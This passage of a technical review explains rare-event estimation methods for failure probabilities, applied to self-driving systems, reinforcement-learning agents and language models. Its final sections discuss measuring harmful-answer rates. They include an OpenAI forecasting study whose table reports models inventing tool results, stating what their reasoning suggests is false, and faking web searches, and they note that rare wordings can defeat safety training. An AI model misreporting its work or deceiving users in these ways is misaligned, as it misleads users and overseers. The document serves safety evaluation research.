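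*Towards Affordable On-track Testing for Autonomous Vehicle* (Huang, Lam and Zhao, 2017) proposed fitting with fewer runs by using predictions from Kriging, a statistical method that interpolates between runs already completed. In a lane-change test with 5,000 cases, five of them dangerous, the model identified three or four of the five and raised no false alarms. Huang and colleagues recommend real simulations for the final estimate whenever feasible, because mistakes there would make the answer wrong, whereas mistakes during fitting only make the proposal less efficient.

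### Splitting applied to a commercial system

A year after the highway study, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used multilevel splitting to estimate how often OpenPilot fails. OpenPilot is a highway driver-assistance system that Comma AI sells for ordinary cars, and it had driven more than 10 million miles at the time.

OpenPilot drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a 1-kilometre stretch of highway with five other cars. The starting positions, driving styles and weather varied at random, and each run lasted up to 10 seconds. A time to collision below 0.1 seconds counted as a failure, so the failures include some extremely close misses as well as crashes.

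About 1 run in 10,000 failed. At an average speed of 20 metres per second, that is one failure in 1,250 miles. The reference value came from 160,000 naive runs. These would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value has a relative error of around 25%. With the same number of runs, splitting had up to 10 times less variance than naive sampling. Naive sampling was better for events more common than about 1 in 1,000.

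Norden and colleagues then used the failures that splitting had found to build a proposal distribution. In place of the cross-entropy method's simple family, they trained a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one while still letting the tester calculate each case's probability. About one draw in ten from the flow was a failure, roughly 1,000 times the rate under naive sampling. The variance of the estimate was about 100 times lower than with naive sampling, even after counting the runs used for splitting. This gain is much larger than the cross-entropy method's on the earlier highway, though the two studies tested different systems in different simulators.

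The failures fell into four groups, which differed in weather (direct sun or rain) and in the cars' relative speeds. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera while OpenPilot was following another car. The vision system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planning system did not account for that uncertainty, and OpenPilot accelerated into the car. Testing the two systems separately would not have revealed this fault.

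The figure of 1 in 1,250 miles applies only to the simulated highway and doesn't measure OpenPilot's record on real roads. CARLA didn't model radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use to detect other vehicles, so some of the simulated crashes might not have happened in practice. The simulation also left out the system that disengages OpenPilot when the driver stops paying attention.

### Neural bridge sampling

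Splitting on OpenPilot used random moves and a hard cutoff at each level. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) replaced the cutoff with the gradual penalty that Tit and colleagues later used on classifiers. This penalty lets the moves follow the gradient of the score. Here too, p comes from a product of ratios between successive values of Z.

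Two further changes give the method its name. The first is bridge sampling, which uses the populations on both sides of each step to estimate a ratio. Write ρ₀(x) and ρ₁(x) for the penalised probabilities before and after a step, without the constants that would make them add up to 1. Then

Z₁/Z₀ = (average of √(ρ₁/ρ₀) over the old population) / (average of √(ρ₀/ρ₁) over the new population)

The square roots keep either average from depending too heavily on a few cases. The estimate is accurate when the two populations overlap well, and the second change increases that overlap by using a normalizing flow to map each population to something close to a standard normal distribution. The mapped populations are more alike, and MCMC can explore them more easily.

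In theory, the gain over naive sampling grows in proportion to 1/(p (ln p)²), where p is the failure rate. The gain should therefore be about 44 times larger at a failure rate of 1 in a million than at 1 in 10,000. The proof assumes that the MCMC moves mix well.

The researchers gave every method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs and repeated each test ten times. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) relative error, calculated from their results.

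| Task | Failures per million | Naive | Splitting | Penalty and gradients, no flow | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 16 | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 23 | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 240 | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

MountainCar is a standard exercise in which a weak car has to climb a hill. Other researchers had formally verified a neural network controller for it, proving that the controller succeeds from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the controller failed 16 times in a million. Splitting did worse than naive sampling here because the failure region was thin and irregular, which made it hard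 to explore with MCMC moves.

All three advanced methods did well on the rockets, which had to land in gusty wind described by 100 numbers. For the first rocket, the squared error of neural bridge sampling was about one hundredth that of naive sampling.

The last two rows come from a car-racing game in which 24 numbers set the shape of the track. The two agents had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one was between two and three times as likely to perform disastrously. The simulator provided no gradients, so the researchers calculated them from a statistical model fitted to earlier runs. Splitting hardly improved on naive sampling. Neural bridge sampling, the strongest method here, reduced the variance by factors of about 5 and 8, much less than on rocket landings. The reference rates came from 2 million naive runs and were themselves uncertain, so these two rows measure only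 the spread of the estimates and would not reveal a consistent bias.

### Disturbances that depend on the situation

In the highway study, each draw fixed the traffic at the start of the run. Many failures come instead from a series of small disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, and the most dangerous disturbance at any moment depends on what the system is doing. For example, a gust from the left threatens a drone tilting to the right but steadies one tilting to the left. A proposal distribution that fixes the gusts in advance can't adjust them to the drone's tilt.

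Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, extended the cross-entropy method to such problems. Their proposal is a neural network that takes the current state s and returns a distribution q(a | s) over the next disturbance a. If the original distribution is π(a | s), the importance weight of a whole run is a product over its steps:

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / q(aₜ | sₜ)

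The system's response to each disturbance has the same probability under the normal and proposal distributions, so these probabilities cancel in the importance weight and the tester doesn't need to know them. The weight is a product of one ratio per disturbance, so it can become extreme in a long run. If the proposal makes each of 20 disturbances twice as likely as normal, the weight is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The weight for a language model's output is the same kind of product, with one ratio for each word or part of a word. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) builds its proposal by altering the model's parameters.

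Corso's team tested the method on a controller that balances a pendulum upright while random pushes disturb it for 20 steps. In one version of the task the pushes came in a few fixed sizes, and in the other they could be any size. The controller fails in about 2 of every 100,000 runs. Each method had 50,000 runs, so naive sampling would find about one failure on average. The table gives each method's average error over ten trials, relative to the true failure rate.

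| Method | Fixed sizes of push | Any size of push |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 99% | 103% |
| Cross-entropy that ignores the state (one to four proposals) | 51–62% | 25–52% |
| State-dependent, one proposal | 22% | 51% |
| State-dependent, two proposals | 18% | 10% |
| State-dependent, four proposals | 11% | 14% |

The 51% error arose because the pendulum can fall to either side, and a single proposal usually learned to push it over on only one. These estimates were about half the true rate, and they varied so little between trials that repeating the test would have made the wrong answer look more reliable. Using two proposals solved the problem because each specialised in one direction, but in a real system the tester wouldn't know how many directions there were.

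The researchers also tried learning the probability of eventual failure for each state and disturbance. The ideal proposal multiplies a disturbance's normal probability by the factor by which the disturbance raises the probability of eventual failure. This resembles applying the failure predictor at every step. This second approach did worse than the first in most settings, with errors of 30% to 56%, probably because its proposals did not specialise. Both approaches failed in early trials with high-dimensional disturbances.

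*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addressed the unstable weights. Its method keeps a population of runs and draws a possible replacement for each one from the proposal. A Metropolis–Hastings rule determines whether the new run replaces the old. Over time the population comes to resemble a sample of failures, so the method can refit the proposal to it without weighting the runs. A smooth approximation to the failure rule allows near misses into the population while failures are still rare. On four simulated systems, including a pendulum, the estimates were more accurate than those from naive sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

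### Recent tests of commercial vehicles

Most of these experiments used research-grade controllers, which fail more often than commercial ones. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. In the simulation, another vehicle moves into the truck's lane while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple planner common in research crashed in 40% of random runs, while the commercial planner crashed in none of its 2,000.

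The team then tried two search methods. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that adds the sensor errors, rewarding it for causing a collision and for using errors that are likely to occur. The other method trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of sensor errors. Each round keeps the 30% of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together and retrains the model on them, much like the cross-entropy method without importance weights.

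| | Runs | Share that ended in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing did far better by this measure, but its collisions mostly followed a similar pattern and required much less probable sensor errors, with an average log-probability of −2,870 compared with −1,491 for the diffusion model. The diffusion model found more varied collisions, with sensor errors about as probable as those in ordinary random runs. The researchers judged that braking could not have prevented four of the diffusion model's nine collisions, and they attributed the other five to the planner.

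Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the truck would crash, because Warner and colleagues did not weight the collisions to calculate a failure probability. The only statistical limit comes from the 2,000 random runs, which had no collisions and so, by the rule of three, put the rate below about 1 in 670 for this scenario. The test was also stricter than normal driving, because the sensor errors were deliberately larger than a sensor that meets its specification should produce.

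*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) also concentrated on finding failures. It tested Apollo, Baidu's driving system, in scenarios reconstructed from real crashes. The search covered 97% of the crash scenarios and 92% of the near-crashes, substantially more than random testing or a genetic algorithm. These figures measure how thoroughly the search explored dangerous conditions, not how often those conditions arise on the road.

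Some companies already use methods from the splitting family. *From Research to Practice*, a 2026 review of driving-system tests, asked industry practitioners about a technique that learns a distribution of traffic scenarios from real data, then estimates the failure probability with subset simulation and MCMC. The practitioners said they used similar techniques in their scenario testing, and the main difficulty was the large number of variables needed to describe a scenario.

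## What do these methods need, and when do they fail without warning?

Three 2018 papers disagree about whether the classical methods suit learned systems. Uesato and colleagues wrote that the cross-entropy method and subset simulation would not work well on their agents, because each episode returned only success or failure. Webb and colleagues ruled out the cross-entropy method because it relies on importance sampling, which they said was well known to scale poorly with the number of input variables. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method in about 500 dimensions and reported a gain.

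All three were largely right about their own problems, which differed in whether a graded score was available, how many variables the input had and how far the proposal distribution could move.

### Score, dimension and proposal family

Without a graded score, the cross-entropy method cannot identify near misses to fit its sampling distribution to. O'Kelly's team used time to collision as the score. For the humanoid, the lowest head height in each episode could have served the same purpose, since it would have shown how close the humanoid came to falling.

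Applying the classical methods to the humanoid would have required more than a score, though. Importance weights and the Metropolis rule ordinarily need a formula for the probability of each starting pose, and the humanoid's poses came from a pool of recordings with no such formula. The same pose could also lead to different scores, because the tester did not control the randomness in each episode. The driving agent was a better candidate, since only twelve numbers described each track and the distance to the wall could have served as a score.

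The number of variables matters because a case's importance weight is often a product with one factor per variable, so small mismatches multiply. Statisticians measure the damage with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would give about the same precision:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Four equal weights give an effective sample size (ESS) of 4. Weights of 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an ESS of 1.06, because a single draw determines nearly the whole estimate.

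Suppose failure depends on a few normally distributed variables, and the proposal is exactly right for those but gives every other variable a standard deviation 10% too large. Each irrelevant variable then multiplies the average squared weight by 1.0154.

| Irrelevant variables | Effective size of 10,000 failing draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,850 |
| 10 | 8,580 |
| 100 | 2,170 |
| 500 | 5 |

This collapse is called weight degeneracy. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, link the instability of normal proposals in high dimensions to the thin shell where their draws fall. With 500 standard normal variables, nearly every draw lies about 22.4 units from the centre, give or take 0.7. Draws from a proposal that is 10% too wide lie about 24.6 units out, so the two shells barely overlap.

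Fitting a proposal to too few cases has the same effect. On the simulated highway, each round fitted the means of 404 network weights to about 50 cases. Even if those 50 had come from the ideal distribution, each mean would typically have been off by 1/√50, or 0.14, standard deviations. Across all 404 means, these errors would multiply the average squared importance weight by about exp(404/50), or 3,200, so 10,000 draws would be about as informative as three.

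O'Kelly and colleagues avoided this by tightly limiting how far each mean could move, which also kept their gain small. This limit helps reconcile their result with the warning from Webb and colleagues. Splitting has no weights to degenerate, but it needs more MCMC moves as the number of variables grows.

### Missed failure regions

Low effective sample size is a useful warning about uneven weights. It gives no warning about a failure region that the proposal never reaches.

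Suppose the input is one standard normal number, and the system fails if it is above 4.75 or below −4.29. The upper region has a probability of 1 in a million and the lower region 9 in a million, so the failure probability p is 10 in a million. A tester who knows only about the upper region uses a normal proposal with mean 4.75 and variance 1.

About half of 10,000 draws will fall in the upper region, and the estimate will be close to 1 in a million, about a tenth of the true value. Its reported relative error will be only 2.3%, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.95 to 1.05 in a million. The 5,000 or so failing draws will have an effective sample size of about 1,600, which gives no sign of a problem. The tester would see the same figures if the lower region did not exist.

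As in the fog example, the estimate is still unbiased. But the chance that any of the 10,000 draws falls in the lower region is less than one in a quadrillion. If one did, its weight would add more than 5 billion to the estimate, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The average over endless repetitions is correct only because it includes these rare, enormous estimates.

Arief, Bai and colleagues proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) that this problem gets worse as failures become rarer. For two-sided failures like these, the true relative variance grows exponentially as the thresholds rise, but the value a tester would calculate from a realistic number of draws grows only in proportion to them.

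This weakens one of the arguments in the DeepMind paper. Uesato and colleagues took the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the failure predictor covered every kind of failure, because badly undersampling one kind would make the variance very large. But a test would reveal that variance only if it happened to draw such a failure. Their conclusion is better supported by the 20 million naive humanoid episodes that they used as a reference.

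Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, gives an example with four equally likely failure regions. A sampler draws letters at random from a four-letter alphabet, and the rare event is that some letter makes up at least half of the sample. With a proposal that favours one letter, the estimate settles at a quarter of the true probability, yet the reported error is small. A proposal that mixes four such proposals, one for each letter, stays within 2% of the true probability. If the regions are known, mixing loses little efficiency, because with k regions the weights in each one are at most k times what they would be under a proposal aimed at that region alone.

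Learned proposals can fail in the same way. In a two-variable problem with failure probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴, Arief and colleagues found that the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave estimates of about half the true probability, usually with a reported relative error below 5%. Estimates from splitting were 30% to 40% too low. A mixture of two normals did well.

In another of their problems, a case failed if it lay outside a five-dimensional ball, so failures could occur in every direction. Cross-entropy estimates with 25, 50 and 75 normal distributions were too low, though using more distributions brought them closer to the true value.

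Missing a region is not always serious. If the lower region in the two-sided example began at −5.7, it would have only 0.6% of the upper region's probability, so leaving it out would hardly change the estimate, but the theoretical variance would still be enormous. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that the usual variance criteria are too strict for this reason. In one of its examples, a tester would almost certainly underestimate p by about 46%, which the paper calls arguably acceptable because the order of magnitude is right.

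That is reasonable if the decision depends only on the order of magnitude, but the tester still needs to know how much is missing. The tester cannot tell from the results in the known region whether 0.6% or 90% is missing. According to the same paper, methods for detecting such underestimates still need to be developed.

### Scores that mislead

A population can also miss failures because the score guides it toward other runs. For safety rules written in formal logic, the score is often robustness, which measures how far a run is from breaking the rule. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large numerical values can dominate this score.

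The earlier aircraft rule sets limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The robustness at any moment is the larger of the two amounts by which the planes' separations exceed these limits. If the planes are 5,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, those amounts are 4,500 and 50 feet, so the robustness is 4,500. Moving the planes 50 feet closer vertically doesn't change it.

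A search will therefore select encounters in which the planes come close horizontally. If the avoidance system reliably separates planes vertically in those encounters, the search can make no further progress, and it may already have discarded the encounters that could have led to a collision. Rescaling the variables can help, but the tester has to know their ranges.

Some failures have no near misses. Suppose a system has a gradual failure with probability 1 in a million and a sudden one with probability 9 in a million, perhaps because a particular combination of sensor readings crashes its controller. Cases close to the sudden failure look safe and score low. Splitting usually finds the sudden failure only if the first population already contains it, because MCMC moves cannot reach it once the level has risen above the scores of the neighbouring cases.

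With a population of 10,000, about 91% of runs start without a sudden failure and give an estimate of about 1 in a million. In most of the others, exactly one starting case is a sudden failure. It survives every round because it has the highest possible score, and its copies stay in the same small region. It represents one ten-thousandth of the original population, so the estimate is about 100 in a million. The average over many runs is the correct 10 in a million, but hardly any single run gives an estimate near that.

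### Which checks would catch a missed region?

Repeating the whole procedure is not a reliable safeguard, because runs can agree when they all miss the same region, as with the pendulum. Gao and Karniadakis demonstrated this on a two-variable problem with three failure regions, one of which became harder to find as the failure threshold rose. They ran an improved version of the cross-entropy method, using a mixture of three distributions, 50 times at each threshold. They also tested their own method, which removes unnecessary distributions from the mixture and adds a heavy-tailed one to produce more extreme draws. The table gives the error of the average estimate and the spread between runs, both as percentages.

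| Threshold | Standard: error of average | Standard: spread | Heavy-tailed: error of average | Heavy-tailed: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2% | 61% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 3.5 | 15% | 32% | 1% | 6% |
| 4.0 | 23% | 18% | 4% | 10% |
| 4.5 | 24% | 7% | 8% | 15% |

As failures became rarer, the standard method's estimates varied less between runs, but their average became less accurate. The estimates probably varied more at the lowest threshold because only some runs found the third region. Hardly any runs seem to have found it at the highest threshold, so their estimates were similar but wrong. A tester comparing only the spread at 4.5 would have chosen the less accurate method. Using six distributions instead of three increased the error to 31%.

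Repeated splitting runs are more likely to expose the sudden failure described above, because each run begins with fresh draws from the input distribution. Ten runs would have a 59% chance of exposing it at least once, and the hundredfold disagreement between runs would be hard to overlook. But those ten runs begin with 100,000 naive draws in total, and naive sampling with that many draws would have had the same chance of finding the failure.

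Mixing the input distribution into the proposal has the same limitation. If half of the 10,000 draws in the two-sided example came from the input distribution, the chance that at least one of those 5,000 draws would land in the lower region would be 4.4%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 333,000 draws from the input distribution.

Adding a wider distribution can do much more when there are few variables. If a tenth of the 10,000 draws came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, about 75 would fall in the lower region. With hundreds of variables, such a distribution would make nearly all of them too extreme at once, and a few draws would carry almost all the weight. Gao and Karniadakis therefore make the tail lighter as the number of variables grows.

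Another check is to make failures common enough for naive sampling to measure, and see whether its estimate agrees with the rare-event method's. In the two-sided example, halving both thresholds to 2.38 and −2.14 would give a true failure rate of 2.5%. A proposal centred on 2.38 would usually give an estimate of about 0.9%, and a few thousand naive draws would be enough to detect the difference.

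The same check would miss the sudden failure. Lowering the threshold would make the gradual failure thousands of times more common, but the sudden one would still occur only 9 times in a million, too rarely to noticeably change the total. Failure regions can also become harder to find as failures get rarer. The standard method's average was within 3% of the true value at a threshold of 3.0, so it could have passed a check there even though it was off by 24% at 4.5.

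### Certifiable importance sampling

The checks above reveal a missed failure region only if someone samples a failure from it. Arief and colleagues' method can put an upper limit on p without such a sample. It assumes that failures are monotone, meaning that if a case fails, every case at least as extreme in all its variables also fails. For example, if a car crashes when the vehicle ahead brakes with a certain force, it should also crash when that vehicle brakes harder.

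A safe run therefore proves every milder case safe. In the two-sided example, failures are monotone in each direction away from zero, so safe runs at 4.7 and −4.2 prove that everything in between is safe. Values outside that range have a total probability of about 15 in a million, which is a valid upper limit on the failure probability. The true value is 10 in a million.

With several variables, each safe run rules out a box of milder cases. The full method has four steps:

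1. Run the system on cases from the cross-entropy method, splitting or another sampler, and label each one safe or failed.
2. Train a neural network to separate the two groups, then adjust its cutoff until everything it calls safe lies inside the proven boxes.
3. Find the most probable point in each part of the remaining region, using an optimisation method that searches the network's output systematically, and aim one part of the proposal at each point.
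4. Estimate the probability of the remaining region by importance sampling.

The last step needs no more runs of the system, because the network determines which cases count as possible failures. The result is an upper limit on p, up to sampling error. The tester can choose how far below p the estimate may fall and the acceptable chance of a larger shortfall. A poor network makes the limit looser, but still valid.

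The network also makes the method more efficient than using the boxes alone. The union of many boxes has a jagged edge, which creates far too many points to sample around. In a simulated test of a car following a human driver, the boxes produced 5,644 such points and the network produced 42. The researchers needed 1,000 simulator runs to get a bound with a reported error of about 1%.

The method also gave valid upper limits on the two-variable problem, even though its starting cases came from the same single normal distribution that had led the cross-entropy method to estimate half the true probability. On a ten-step random walk, the limits were up to 2.5 times the true probability.

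These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The tester must know the formula for the input distribution, and its tails must fall off quickly, as a normal distribution's do. The guarantees also assume monotonicity, which is harder to establish. For the car-following test, which had 15 random variables, the researchers supported this assumption with plots of pairs of the first five variables. Monotonicity is plausible in that test because sharper braking by the car ahead is generally more dangerous.

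The assumption that failures are monotone is much less plausible for images, where making a pixel brighter may correct a mistake as easily as cause one. The 404 network weights on the simulated highway have no natural order from mild to extreme either. If the assumption is wrong, a failure can lie inside a box the method has marked as safe, and the upper limit can be too low without warning. Arief and colleagues suggest that testers might learn new variables in which failures are monotone, but leave this to future work.

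### What each method requires

The choice of method depends partly on what the tester can observe and control.

| | Failure predictor | Multilevel splitting | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable score | Not needed, although a graded score can help | Essential, and it should rise towards every important kind of failure | Needed unless early batches already contain failures |
| Computable densities | Not needed if the tester can draw from the input distribution | MCMC usually needs probability ratios; splitting a run partway through does not | Needed for both the input distribution and the proposal |
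| Saved states | Not needed | Needed only to continue runs from a checkpoint | Not needed |
| Related weaker agents | Essential, and they should fail in similar places | Not needed | Not needed |
| Cheap evaluations | Least important: 15,000 episodes for the humanoid estimate | Most important: often millions of evaluations with MCMC | Important when there are many variables: 600,000 runs for the lidar policy on the highway |

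## What exactly is being estimated when the system is a language model?

For a simulated car or humanoid, the simulator largely defines the failure probability p. With a language model, the tester has to decide which prompts to count and what makes an answer a failure, and either decision can change p a hundredfold.

### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program uses these probabilities to draw the next token. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so a prompt gets the same answer every time.

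A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 has probability 0.009. This makes importance weights easy to calculate when the answers come from a second model whose probabilities the tester can also see.

The probability of failure is much harder to compute, because it is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

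### Random prompts and random answers

A failure can come from an unusual prompt or from an unlucky draw in reply to a common one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set the temperature to zero, so only the prompt was random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, held the prompt fixed and estimated the chance that a randomly drawn answer to it is harmful. Call this chance the per-prompt risk, r(x). The failure probability in use is its average over the input distribution π:

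p = Σ π(x) r(x)

The per-prompt risk corresponds to f\*(x), the humanoid's chance of falling from a given start.

Testing each prompt once can miss a lot of risk. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Small changes in wording can also affect the risk. Phi-4's estimated risk was about 1 in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

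An invented example shows how the two kinds of randomness combine.

| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Risk per answer | Failures in ten million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 99.9% | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| Harmful request in plain words | 0.1% | 1 in 2,500 | 4 |
| Rare wording that defeats the safety training | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 | 5 |

The total is 10 failures in ten million answers, so p is 1 in a million. Someone who studied only the plain harmful requests, however thoroughly, would miss six of the ten failures. The value of p also depends on how often people repeat their requests. A user who repeats a plain harmful request 10,000 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If many users did this, harmful requests would make up a larger share of prompts and p would rise, even though the model had not changed.

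A tester who wants p should generally spread the answers over as many prompts as possible. With n random prompts and m answers to each, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (Var(r) + E[r(1 − r)]/m)

Drawing more answers per prompt reduces only the second term. In the example, drawing 100 answers per prompt gives about 26 times the variance of drawing the same total number of answers from 100 times as many prompts, one per prompt. The smaller set of prompts will usually contain none of the rare wordings. Drawing repeated answers makes sense when prompts are scarce or when the question is about one particular prompt.

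### Three sources of prompts

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of prompts that people type into a chatbot, which changes with the news, the season and the model's abilities. Researchers have used three substitutes for it.

Wu and Hilton drew every token of the prompt independently from a stated list of probabilities. Their eight distributions included strings of hexadecimal characters, a scream in capital letters and random English words, such as "is invent School not found from". The probability of a prompt is then the product of its tokens' probabilities, so importance sampling and MCMC both work. The researchers could also check the estimates against about 4 billion random prompts per distribution. Almost nobody writes prompts like these, so such a test can measure how accurate an estimation method is but not how often a model fails in use.

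*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) used a second, smaller model, the surrogate, to generate prompts. For each prompt, a fixed formula turned 200 normally distributed random numbers into 40 points in the space where the surrogate represents tokens. The token nearest to each point went into the prompt. The 200 numbers have a known distribution, which makes splitting possible. The tested model can be a commercial one that returns only text.

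The result depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, two recent models fell into endless repetition at similar rates, 5.7% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 5.0% for Qwen3.8-27B. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the rates were 0.6% and 0.09%, so Nemotron appeared about seven times as prone to repetition as Qwen3.8. Eshra and colleagues stress that changing the surrogate changes the quantity being measured, and that none of their figures estimates how common the behaviour is in use. The prompts are unlike ordinary traffic; a safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method offers a comparison of models on identical, reproducible prompts.

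The third option is to sample real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations between users and an older model and cut each off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model wrote the next answer, and a judge checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. After each release, they applied the same judge to real traffic and compared the rates. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

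| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning suggests is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

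The typical forecast across all the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful where behaviour had changed, and was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 rates that moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

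Williams and colleagues also reran GPT-5.4 on its own traffic to check how much of the error came from changes in what users ask. Most of the largest errors came instead from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old prompts were therefore a reasonable stand-in for new ones over a few months, although the researchers warn that this may not hold after a large jump in a model's abilities. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product, so even a perfect estimate of p describes a particular period.

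It also describes only some users, because the sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. People planning to misuse a model may well be more common among those left out.

In *SCARCE*, Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that a fraction η of users are attackers, so p is (1 − η) times the failure rate for ordinary users plus η times the rate for attackers. If attackers succeed in 20% of attempts and ordinary users almost never see a failure, p is 2 in 10,000 when η is 1 in 1,000, and 2 in a million when η is 1 in 100,000. This gives a clear answer for a given η, but the tester still has to find out what η is.

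The main weakness of traffic samples is in measuring rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The GPT-5.2 sample used for the GPT-5.4 forecast had about 200,000 conversations, so a behaviour that rare would typically appear once. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, as Uesato and colleagues did with the humanoid's recorded poses.

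This works only for prompts that are in the pool. In the invented example, half of all failures come from wordings that make up one prompt in a million. A pool of 200,000 prompts would contain none of these wordings 82% of the time, and neither reweighting nor millions of repeated answers would then reveal those failures. If the pool contained one such prompt, these wordings would have five times their true share, and the estimate would settle at 3 in a million instead of 1.

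Testers outside the company have access to less data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Testers can therefore use public conversations to estimate roughly how often a common problem occurs.

### False alarms at low rates

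A tester can read a collision from the simulator, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. With millions of answers, testers usually use a judge, which is an automatic classifier or another language model. Wu and Hilton avoided the problem by defining failure as one particular token, while Eshra and colleagues measured length and repetition. Angell and colleagues needed a judge, which scored answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. They counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful, so that cutoff is part of the definition of their p.

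Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and a its false alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags. The share of all answers flagged is

m = s·p + a(1 − p)

Suppose the true failure rate p is 1 in a million, the false-alarm rate a is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches every failure. Ten million answers would then contain about 10 real failures and 1,000 false alarms, so the flagged rate would be 101 times the true one. If the judge missed half the failures, it would flag about 1,005 answers instead of 1,010, a difference too small to distinguish from chance variation.

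False alarms are already a problem when the event being measured is much more common. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs every day. If one view in 1,000 breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags one harmless view in 1,000, about half of all flags are wrong. The team therefore tunes its judge mainly to avoid false alarms.

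The judge may also have affected the repeated-answer results. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one answer from a model that refused a request all 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, though, Angell and colleagues found a flagged answer for only 18% of requests. If the judge's errors were spread evenly, its false alarm rate on that model was below about 1 in 50,000, but it could have been higher on the others.

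OpenAI used the same judge for both the forecasts and the later measurements, so the accuracy of the forecasts is not evidence that the judge was right. A false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 could by itself explain most of the forecast for extremism.

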